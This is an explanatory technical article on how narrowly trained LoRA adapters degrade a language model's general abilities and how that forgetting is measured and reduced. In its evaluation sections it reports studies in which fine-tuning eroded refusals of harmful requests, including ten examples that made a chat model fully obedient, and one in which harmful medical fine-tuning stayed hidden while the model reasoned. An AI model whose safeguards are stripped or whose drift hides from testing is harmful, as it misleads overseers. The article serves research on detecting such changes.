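# How a Narrowly Trained LoRA Adapter Can Degrade a Pretrained Model's General Abilities

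## What a LoRA adapter is and how it can affect unrelated tasks

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for teaching a large language model a new task without changing the model's own weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers add a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, and train only those. This takes fewer computing resources than training the whole model, and LoRA has become the leading method of its kind. But an adapter trained on one kind of data often stays active for every input, so it can weaken abilities that developers didn't intend to change. For instance, the model may answer unfamiliar questions less well or get worse in languages missing from the adapter's training data.

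### Pretraining, fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. The model processes an enormous quantity of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. The largest models have more than a trillion weights and learn from tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines. The resulting base model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as translating or summarising from an instruction alone (called zero-shot).

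Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually prompts paired with the answers a developer wants. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so each new task produces another complete copy of the model. In *LoRA*, the Microsoft paper that introduced LoRA adapters, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated the storage needed for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. A hundred fully fine-tuned versions would take up about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for one base model and a hundred adapters.

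Any further training risks catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. Researchers have known about this risk since around 1990. In a review of the early work, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) credits one paper by McCloskey and Cohen and another by Ratcliff with bringing the problem to notice. McCloskey and Cohen first trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, accuracy on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right.

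Both papers attribute the difficulty to the network's single set of shared weights. Because such networks use the same weights for old and new problems, they generalise well, but a correction for one problem also disturbs the others. After three decades of progress, modern deep networks still tend to lose what they learned before when they train on something new, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

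LoRA looks at first like a way around this, because it leaves the shared weights alone. The equation shows why it isn't.

### The equation and the parameter count

A language model consists largely of weight matrices arranged in layers. Each matrix takes in a list of numbers, a vector x, and multiplies it to give another vector, h = W₀x. LoRA adds a second term:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

- x is the input vector, with n entries, and h is the output vector, with m entries.
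- W₀ is the base model's weight matrix, with m rows and n columns. It stays frozen, meaning that training never changes it.
- A is a matrix with r rows and n columns, and B is a matrix with m rows and r columns. These two make up the adapter for this layer, and they are the only parts that training changes.
- r is the rank, a small whole number that the developer chooses.
- α (alpha) is a constant, also the developer's choice. The fraction α/r is the scaling factor, which sets how strongly the adapter's output counts.

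In the second term, A reduces the n entries of x to r numbers, and B expands those into a vector of the same length as h. The layer then scales this vector and adds it to the base layer's output. Hu and colleagues started A at random values and B at zero, so the adapter initially adds nothing, and every later difference from the base model comes from training.

Training a full m × n matrix means training mn numbers, whereas a rank-r adapter has only r(m + n). *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) gives this difference as the reason fine-tuning is feasible on limited hardware. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, the full matrix has 16,777,216 entries and the adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.39% of that number.

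The adapter can change all 16.8 million entries of the combined matrix, even though it has only 0.39% as many parameters. The product BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and each of its entries is a sum of eight products, so the entries are generally all nonzero. The low rank limits how the combined matrix can differ from the base model's. Its entries cannot change independently, and for any input, the adapter's contribution to h is a weighted sum of the same eight vectors, the columns of B.

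In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue from this that LoRA is just as prone to overwriting knowledge as full fine-tuning. Their adapters were all smaller than 0.5% of the model. The premise is arithmetic, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A change confined to eight directions could in principle do less harm than an unrestricted one, and only experiments can show whether it does.

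### Interference in two dimensions

A layer with two inputs and two outputs can show how an adapter affects a task it was not trained for. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. Let A be the row (1, 1) and B the column (1, 0), with a scaling factor of 1. Suppose the adapter's target task contains only the input (1, 0), and the developer wants the output (2, 0).

| Input x | Base output W₀x | Ax | Adapter's addition BAx | New output h |
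|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), target task | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1), unrelated | (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The adapter does what the developer wanted on the target task. But A also maps the unrelated input (0, 1) to 1, so B adds the same vector there and changes the output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). This is called interference, which means that an active adapter changes the model's behaviour on inputs outside the target task. Forgetting is the resulting drop in general abilities that researchers measure. A maps the third input, (1, −1), to zero, so B adds nothing and the output stays the same.

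The target task did not require the side effect. If A had been (1, 0), the adapter would have handled the target input equally well without changing the output for (0, 1). Any row of the form (1, c) fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of c. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, corrects A in proportion to the training inputs, and the second entry of every training input is zero. The second entry of A so keeps its random starting value, unless the developer adds a rule that shrinks unused weights. Once B moves away from zero, that leftover value begins to affect the output for (0, 1).

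Real layers are far bigger, which helps a little. With 4,096 inputs and rank 8, the inputs that A maps to zero fill at least 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions. But A maps an input to zero, leaving the layer's output unchanged, only if the input is at right angles to all eight rows of A. The internal vectors that a model computes for different tasks are rarely so neatly separated. French argued in the early 1990s that catastrophic forgetting came largely from overlap between a network's internal representations of old and new material, and most of the early remedies in his review work by reducing that overlap. The same problem arises in LoRA when the inputs from an unrelated task overlap with the rows of A.

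### Attached and merged adapters

Freezing the weights keeps the stored base model unchanged, but its behaviour can still change while the adapter is active, because the next layer receives h, the sum of both terms, instead of W₀x alone. The later layers are frozen too, but they now get inputs that differ from the ones pretraining fitted them to, and the difference can grow or shrink as it passes through them. Ordinary fine-tuning scores the model only on the target examples, so it doesn't penalize a change that ruins some other ability as long as the target answers improve. Riemer and colleagues describe the cause similarly, as a mismatch between the current task's data and the data behind the model's past abilities. The more consecutive steps training takes on the current data, the less likely those steps are to suit the earlier data.

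Because the pretrained weights W₀ stay frozen, the base model's abilities can be recovered. An attached adapter is a separate pair of matrices beside W₀, and software can skip it. For the widely used Transformers library, Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives one command that disables all adapters, which restores the base model's output, and another that re-enables them. McCloskey and Cohen's network could not be restored this way, because learning the new sums had changed the weights that produced the old ones. A system that disabled an attached adapter at the right times could keep the old abilities.

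Developers can also merge the adapter, computing W₀ + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W₀. In the two-dimensional example, the merged matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Merging removes the small delay caused by the extra multiplication, but developers can no longer simply switch the adapter off. Hu and colleagues pointed out that subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W₀. Hugging Face's software manual *LoRA* distinguishes a merge that developers can later undo from one that discards the adapter and leaves a standalone model. After the second kind, developers need a saved copy of the base model or the adapter to get the base model back.

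An attached adapter and its merged version give identical outputs in exact arithmetic, but their outputs can differ on a computer because the merged weights are rounded to a format with limited precision. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured this effect on a model of 120 billion weights with a deliberately tiny adapter. A weight in the common 16-bit format BF16 changes only if the update reaches half a rounding step, which is roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's size. Their median update was 1.5% of one step. Merging removed about two thirds of the update's overall size (its norm), and 93% when they merged the same adapter into a release that uses 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The update that remained also pointed in a substantially different direction from the original.

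Larger updates survive rounding better, so most adapters should lose less than this one did. But the discrepancy also appears in more ordinary work. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and attached versions of 51 trained adapters on 3,406 test prompts. The two versions gave the same answer on 92.4% to 99.1% of the prompts, depending on the adapter, and only three adapters met the standard of agreement that the researchers had set in advance. In a study of forgetting, a merged model may seem to have kept its general abilities partly because rounding erased some of the adapter, and a score for one version is weak evidence about the other.

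### What narrow data means

Training data are narrow when the examples all come from one task, subject, format or language, and so cover only a small part of what users may later ask of the model. A collection of 200,000 financial headlines with category labels is narrow despite its size.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained separate models on four real customer tasks (security, leasing, support and documents), using 5,000 examples of each, and scored every model on all four. After eight passes through the data, the models trained on security, support and documents scored between 0.32 and 0.66 higher than the base model on their own tasks. The base model was already good at leasing, so training on that task barely improved its score. Every model scored lower than the base model on the tasks it had not trained on, by between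 0.05 and 0.44.

These figures average LoRA and full fine-tuning runs, so they do not isolate the effect of an adapter. The learning rate (the size of each training step) was tuned for each method, at around 0.001 for LoRA and far lower for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues did compare the two methods on a general test of instruction following, where scores fell by similar amounts. Riemer and colleagues trained only adapters, using 1,000 examples of a task and a learning rate of 0.0001. They report an average gain of 2.5 points on the target task and a loss of 15.4 points on general benchmarks.

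Losses on this scale are not inevitable. Ashkboos and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to sort financial news into 35 types of event, using a single pass over those 200,000 headlines. Their best adapters improved on the target task and stayed close to the base model on general knowledge, graduate-level science and instruction following. Four of the five best runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, and four of the five used an α of only 8, which makes the scaling factor a quarter. The researchers had searched a grid of settings and kept only the runs that beat the base model on every test, including the general ones, so the result is weak evidence of how a typical adapter behaves.

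## How lost general ability is measured

Researchers measure forgetting by running the same broad set of tests on the base model with and without the adapter, then comparing the scores. The results depend on which abilities the tests cover and how researchers combine the scores. They also depend on how researchers treat wrong answers, because a model may fail a question that it would answer correctly with a different prompt.

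### The basic comparison

The runs with and without the adapter need the same questions, prompts and scoring rules, or the effect of different wording could be mistaken for a change in ability. Researchers should also test the adapter in the form that users will get, either attached to the base model or merged into its weights, since rounding can make the two behave differently.

They then report two results side by side. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, define them as follows:

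- The gain is accuracy on the target task after training, minus accuracy before.
- The change in general ability is average accuracy on the general tests after training, minus the average before. A negative number means forgetting.

A small loss of general ability is a good result only if the adapter also improved at its target task, since an adapter that learns nothing causes no forgetting. Joshi and colleagues therefore picked target tasks on which their base models had room to improve. Where they had enough questions, they used one part of each test to choose among training runs, based on both gain and retention, and kept another part for the reported results. Without that split, the chosen run may have scored best only by luck on those particular questions.

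An average over several tests can hide a serious loss. If one score falls by 20 points and four others rise by 5 points each, the average change is zero. *InstructReplay* (2026) avoids this by counting any rise as zero. Its forgetting score is the mean decline over five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), which would be 4 points in this example. The paper also reports the largest single decline, here 20 points. However, because random rises don't offset random falls, the forgetting score tends to be above zero even when the model's abilities haven't changed.

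The apparent size of a loss also depends on how it is expressed. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 60% to 56%, the model has lost 4 points, or 6.7% of its starting score. Guessing would get 25%, so the margin above chance has shrunk from 35 points to 31, a loss of 11%.

### What the tests should cover

A narrow adapter can damage any ability that its training data leave out, so a test suite needs to cover much more than the target task. Each common type of test also misses some kinds of damage.

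| Ability | Typical test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Whether the model can still write a usable answer of its own |
| Reasoning | GSM8K: school maths problems | Worse reasoning that still reaches the right number |
| Code | HumanEval: 164 Python problems | Small drops, because there are so few problems |
| Instruction following | IFEval: constraints that a program can check, such as letter case | Whether the answer is any good |
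| Other languages | MGSM: 250 maths problems, each in ten languages | Working in the wrong language, if only the final number counts |
| Refusals | HarmBench: harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |

Multiple-choice tests may understate the loss, because most of the drop that Joshi and colleagues measured was on tests where the model had to write its answer. Standard tests may also leave out the instruction that matters most to a particular developer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned for nutrition. When a query wasn't about food, the parent model acknowledged this 99.6% of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 10.7% of the time. A test of factual knowledge would probably not have detected this change.

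Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, so a test suite needs both kinds of request. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B chat, then read the model's responses to 50 harmful instructions. The original model refused 32 of them. It refused 24 with an adapter trained on recent news articles and 16 with one trained on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Neither dataset was meant to teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

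Test settings can also hide damage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who tests with reasoning on and later disables it to save money could miss the problem.

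### CapTrack

The broadest of these test suites is CapTrack, which Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, assembled from 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items. They sort abilities into three groups:

- "Can" covers what a model is able to do with an ideal prompt, including knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages.
- "Will" covers what it does by default, such as whether it refuses and how long its answers are.
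- "How" covers how reliably it carries out instructions, for instance by keeping to a format, using tools or remembering commitments over several turns.

Each result is a percentage change from the model's starting score. A fall of up to 1% counts as no forgetting, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major, and over 20% as catastrophic. Other language models act as judges for 14 of the 52 metrics. When the researchers compared ten judges, the measured changes varied by only about 1.1 points.

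Thede and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights. In the main experiments, they used full fine-tuning and trained each model for a single pass over 60,000 prompts paired with answers, at a very low learning rate of 0.000001. Half of the examples were legal or medical, and half were general.

Wide coverage matters because training can damage one ability while leaving others intact. After legal training, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model's scores for knowledge and instruction following rose slightly, by 0.4% and 0.7%, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. Across the legal experiments, multilingual scores fell by up to 29.4% (for Llama), and Gemma's score for attempting underspecified requests fell by 54.9%. Llama and Gemma also wrote much shorter answers. Results varied considerably between model families, and Qwen was fairly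 stable outside multilingual tasks. Model size had no consistent effect.

The training method strongly affected forgetting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. Average forgetting was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for ordinary training on answers when the amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate were matched.

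Half the training data were general, so these figures are better evidence of where to look for damage than of how much a narrow adapter will do. The losses are also relative, so a fall from 10% to 7.5% and a fall from 80% to 60% both count as 25% and land in the catastrophic band, although far more answers changed in the second case. Some changes aren't damage, such as shorter answers, which a lawyer may well prefer.

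### Comparing output probabilities

Accuracy changes only when an answer changes. Researchers can detect smaller shifts by looking at the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Let p be the base model's probabilities and q the adapted model's. Three measures are common, each averaged over many positions in a text:

- **Loss on general text** is −ln q(actual next token). It is the ordinary training loss, and it rises when the adapted model predicts the text less well.
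- **KL divergence** is the sum, over every possible token v, of p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise.
- **Cross-entropy against the base model's predictions** is −ln q(base model's predicted token). Kalajdzievski used this as his measure of forgetting. The formula is the same as for ordinary loss, except that the base model supplies the target token.

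They can disagree. Suppose the base model gives the three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the adapted model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the text continues with the second token.

| Measure | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the text | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.21 |
| Cross-entropy against the base model's prediction | 0.51 | 1.20 |

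Loss on the text has improved, while the other two measures show a change. Kalajdzievski's measure doesn't start at zero, because the base model gives its own prediction a probability below 1. The measure is closely related to KL divergence. If the target were the base model's full set of probabilities instead of one token, the cross-entropy would equal the KL divergence plus a constant that the adapter can't affect.

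Kalajdzievski gave three reasons for preferring his measure to ordinary loss. First, a base model that was already bad at predicting some text has little to forget there, so the loss barely changes. Second, the adapted model may improve on one part of the text and get worse on another, and the two changes cancel out. Third, the base model may have given the actual next token a low probability, which training may barely change.

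Kalajdzievski supported this with a LoRA adapter trained on 6,400 OpenOrca examples. Accuracy on the harder questions of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the adapted model chose the same answer as the base model on 67.2% of the questions. He concluded that the adapted model was succeeding or failing on a different 32.8% of them. This is an overstatement, since some of the changed answers must have gone from one wrong option to another. Based on the published figures, anywhere from about 2% to 17% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong.

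KL divergence has the same weakness. It also measures change, so a correction counts against the adapter as much as a new mistake. A larger change doesn't reliably mean more forgetting, either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new training data was the best predictor of forgetting in a simple network. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, larger divergence went with larger drops in maths and instruction following. On biomedical questions, the correlation between divergence and the drop in instruction following was often negative. Neither result is strong, because there were only six data points for each combination of model and task. Both studies also measured divergence on the training data, so they don't show how well divergence on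 general text would predict forgetting.

### Counting individual answers

Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after training separates damage from improvement. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts questions that go from right to wrong as forgetting, and those that go from wrong to right as backward transfer. The paper argues for keeping the two counts separate because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

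If the four-option test from earlier had 1,000 questions, correct answers would fall from 600 to 560. This could happen if 100 answers went from right to wrong and 60 went from wrong to right. Forgetting would then be 10% and backward transfer 6%, and the 4-point fall in accuracy would be the difference between them.

Some of these changes are just lucky guesses that didn't repeat. To correct for them, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If a is accuracy, lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. They also assume that guesses before and after training are independent, so the forgetting expected from chance alone is

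(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example this is 0.4/3 × 0.44, or 5.9%. Subtracting it from 10% leaves 4.1% as real forgetting. The chance figure for backward transfer is also 5.9%, which leaves almost nothing of the 6%. (The paper's own illustration is a fall from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, where it puts corrected forgetting at about 6%. Its formula gives 8%.)

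The assumption of independent guesses is doubtful for a light adapter. Most of the model is unchanged, so it will often make the same guess before and after training. Suppose only 40 answers had changed in the example, all from right to wrong. Forgetting would be 4%, less than the 5.9% expected from chance, so the corrected figure would be zero even though accuracy had fallen by 4 points. It's safer to publish the raw counts alongside the corrected ones.

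### Random error

A 4-point fall could also come from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 63%.

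The base and adapted models answer the same questions, and Miller recommends analysing the differences question by question. If 100 answers change from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the 4-point fall has a standard error of 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the loss is then 1.5 to 6.5 points, which excludes zero. If the two models had taken separate tests of this size, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same fall would not be statistically significant. The question-by-question analysis only requires keeping the individual answers.

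Two further precautions help when models sample their answers at random. One is to sample several answers to each question. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The other is to compare the unchanged model with itself, as Kaplan does before measuring any drift. The difference should be zero, apart from noise.

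A benchmark score has a larger margin of error when the questions are related. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each written in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in Spanish will often fail it in German. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error for one set of real results from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The side effects of training also depend on the random seed, which changes things like the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Joshi and colleagues repeated their runs with three seeds. When they fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bar exam questions, the average loss in general ability was 9.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7 between seeds. A difference of a point or two between single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method causes less forgetting than another.

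### Lost, hidden or misread

Scoring software can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put their answers inside Python programs, where the software could miss them. Others answered a multiple-choice maths question with the number instead of the letter of the option. These models had become worse at following instructions, which is a real loss, but their scores made it look like a loss of knowledge. CapTrack separates the two by also measuring how often software can read the answer. Showing the model a few worked examples of the format also helps.

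A model may still have an ability even when it gives a plainly wrong answer. In 2024 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit task inference. A prompt rarely specifies its task completely, so a model's output depends on which kind of task the prompt most resembles. After narrow training, more prompts trigger the behaviour the model has just learned. Their main evidence was that a different prompt could bring back abilities that seemed lost.

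Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used retraining to test whether facts a model seemed to have forgotten were still in its weights. They trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people, at a learning rate of 0.000005. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. When they then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, it got nearly all of the other half right. Even when they waited until after the full course of training on new people to retrain it, it got 96% right. The retraining had not included the facts needed for those answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

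Zheng and colleagues found something similar with refusals. Ten training examples designed to make Llama 2 7B chat obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This result is less convincing because refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might have taught it even to a model that had never had any safety training. Training such a model on the same ten refusals would test this.

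Hidden abilities can eventually be lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on English and French, then continued with English only. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but a little French training at that point restored the language at once. After about 100 steps, the model's internal representations of French began to deteriorate, and relearning became much harder. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model quickly loses access to old knowledge, and that the knowledge itself then erodes slowly. Training OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on new facts made its recall of old facts collapse. Removing the largest component from each matrix's weight change brought most of the old facts back, while removing a random component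 of the same size had no such effect.

Luo, Palit and their colleagues changed the models' own weights, whereas developers can undo the effects of an attached LoRA adapter by switching it off. While the adapter is on, an ability may still be hidden or unusable. Users who write ordinary prompts lose it either way, but the distinction affects the repair, because a better prompt or a few extra training examples may be enough to recover a hidden ability.

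### Measuring other languages

Loss can be measured on text in any language, but loss per token is a poor way to compare languages because the same sentence may take far more tokens in Thai than in English. Researchers often use bits per byte instead. They add up the loss over a text, divide by ln 2 to convert it to bits, and divide by the text's length in bytes. For example, a 100-byte passage of 25 tokens with an average loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 50. Dividing by 0.693 gives about 72 bits, or 0.72 bits per byte. Scripts also differ in bytes per character, so the most reliable comparison is between the base and adapted models on the same text.

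Low loss shows that a model can predict a language, but not that it will write in it when asked. Multiple-choice tests such as Belebele don't show this either, because the model only has to pick an option. Luo and colleagues separated reading French from writing it by measuring how well their model predicted English text that followed a French passage. The model kept this ability much longer than its ability to predict French.

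Translation tests require the model to write text, but their scores can be misleading. BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A low average could mean poor translations throughout, or good ones mixed with some in the wrong language. Metrics such as COMET use a multilingual neural network to compare meanings, and may give a high score to a sentence with the right meaning in the wrong language.

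Language identification software labels the language of each output, so researchers can report how often the model used the language requested. The labels are less reliable for short answers, closely related languages and text that mixes two languages, and the software doesn't detect fluent nonsense in the right language. So someone who knows the language should also read a sample of the raw output. Harmon and colleagues read outputs from a maths model that seemed to have forgotten material in many subjects. Much of the apparent forgetting came from the model no longer following the prompt properly, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages.

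## Which parts of the weight change cause the damage, and how to restrict them

Palit and colleagues restored most of a model's forgotten facts by removing only the largest component of each weight change. If a small part of the change causes most of the damage, developers could restrict that part and keep the rest. Palit and colleagues trained all the model's weights, but other researchers have found something similar in LoRA adapters. Several remedies follow from that research.

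### Singular vectors

Any matrix is a sum of simple components, and a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds them:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far an input points in the direction v, multiplies the result by the strength σ, and outputs it in the direction u. The directions u and v are called singular vectors, and σ is called a singular value. The u directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the v directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first entry of its input and leaves the second unchanged. Its stronger component has σ = 3 and u = v = (1, 0), and its weaker component has σ = 1 and u = v = (0, 1).

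A rank-r adapter adds the update ΔW = (α/r)BA, which has at most r nonzero singular values, to the base matrix W₀. If the update is small, or mostly uses directions that already have large singular values in W₀, the combined matrix keeps roughly the same singular vectors as W₀. If the update is large and uses directions that are weak in W₀, a new singular vector appears among those with the largest singular values.

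### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) calls these new vectors intruder dimensions. A singular vector of the adapted matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of W₀ is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In two dimensions, every direction has a similarity of at least 0.71 with one of the old vectors, ignoring sign. In n dimensions this minimum is 1/√n, or about 0.016 for n = 4,096, so a new vector in a large matrix can be nearly at right angles to all the old ones.

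To count intruders, the researchers decomposed each weight matrix before and after training. They compared each of the adapted matrix's ten strongest output directions with all the original matrix's output directions, then added up the intruders across the model. The count depends on the similarity threshold, so they repeated it for a range of thresholds.

The experiments covered RoBERTa-base, a small older model, after training on six text classification tasks, and 7-billion-weight Llama models that others had trained on code, maths or instructions. Adapters produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16, and in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models and a Llama 2 adapter with a rank of 2,048 had almost none.

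Models with more intruders had usually forgotten more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97 for rank-8 RoBERTa adapters trained at several learning rates, and 0.59 for Llama 2 7B. The number of intruders had no significant correlation with accuracy on the target task. Higher learning rates produced both more intruders and more forgetting, so the correlation between the two doesn't show that intruders caused the forgetting. The number of intruders also doesn't measure how much of the update lies in them. *VeFA* (2025) reports that this share can be large in a layer with a moderate number of intruders and small in a layer with many.

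### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculated that an intruder should appear roughly when the largest singular value of ΔW exceeds a threshold that depends on all the singular values of W₀. They tested this on 18 adapters for seven base models, scaling each adapter to a range of strengths. The formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of matrices.

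That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving every matrix its adapter's median threshold would have scored 83%. However, finding that median requires measuring the thresholds that the formula is meant to predict. The formula also ranks the matrices within a model fairly well, which a single threshold can't do.

The base models differed greatly. With a rank-256 maths adapter at a learning rate of 0.0002, 91% of the matrices in Mistral 7B had an intruder, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and none in OLMo 2 7B. Forgetting followed the thresholds. Across 16 adapters, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose to 1.5 times the base model's value at between 0.8 and 2.3 times the median threshold. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

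The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. An adapter has to fit its whole update into r directions, while full fine-tuning on the same data spread its update over roughly 345 directions in Llama and 385 in Qwen, and its strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength in models that had already finished training. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ and singular vectors u and v, and computed

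W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows some of their results, with forgetting measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. Both changes are percentages of the value before shrinking.

| Model and target task | Rank | λ | Target accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
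| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Mild shrinking, with λ at 0.7, reduced forgetting by between 4% and 33% across 12 trained models, while target accuracy changed little (between −2.7% and +1.3%). Stronger shrinking sometimes lowered accuracy a lot, especially at low ranks, where one component may hold much of what the adapter has learned. Most of the forgetting remained in nearly every case, although the researchers shrank only one intruder per matrix.

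As a control, they shrank an original component of similar strength instead, and forgetting increased. This is a weak control, because the original component holds pretrained knowledge and shrinking it was likely to cause forgetting. A better control would remove an equally large part of the adapter's own update.

Xie and Alanwar came closer to that. They divided each model's matrices into those above and below the predicted threshold, then applied the adapter to one group at a time, keeping the total size of the update equal. In Mistral 7B, at twice the normal strength, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when the adapter was applied to the matrices above the threshold, and to 39 when it was applied to the others. They describe this as a 240-fold difference, but only three of Mistral's 224 adapted matrices were in the second group. The split in Qwen2.5-7B was more even, with 143 matrices above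 the threshold and 53 below. There, at four times the normal strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 for the group above and 2.69 for the group below. Matrices above the threshold therefore do more damage for the same size of update, but the difference outside Mistral is modest.

### Training on several tasks in turn

If each new task adds its own intruders, a model that learns many tasks in sequence should gradually get worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the adapter into the weights after each one and starting a new adapter for the next. Before testing the model on any task, they retrained the small output layer that chooses the label, so a low score meant that the rest of the model had become less useful for that task.

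LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. After that, performance on earlier tasks fell much faster in the LoRA models, and fastest in those with the lowest ranks. Each new task added more intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its original structure. The paper concludes that developers should keep a separate adapter for each task and not combine them. The result concerns merged adapters, so it doesn't apply to a system that loads one adapter at a time.

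### Shrinking the whole update

The simplest remedy is to weaken the entire adapter after training:

W = W₀ + λΔW

Multiplying the weight change by λ is the same as averaging the base and adapted weights, with a share of λ for the adapted ones. If the adapter is still attached, developers can do this by multiplying its scaling factor by λ. They don't need to retrain anything or find the intruder dimensions, but they do need test questions for both general abilities and the target task to choose λ.

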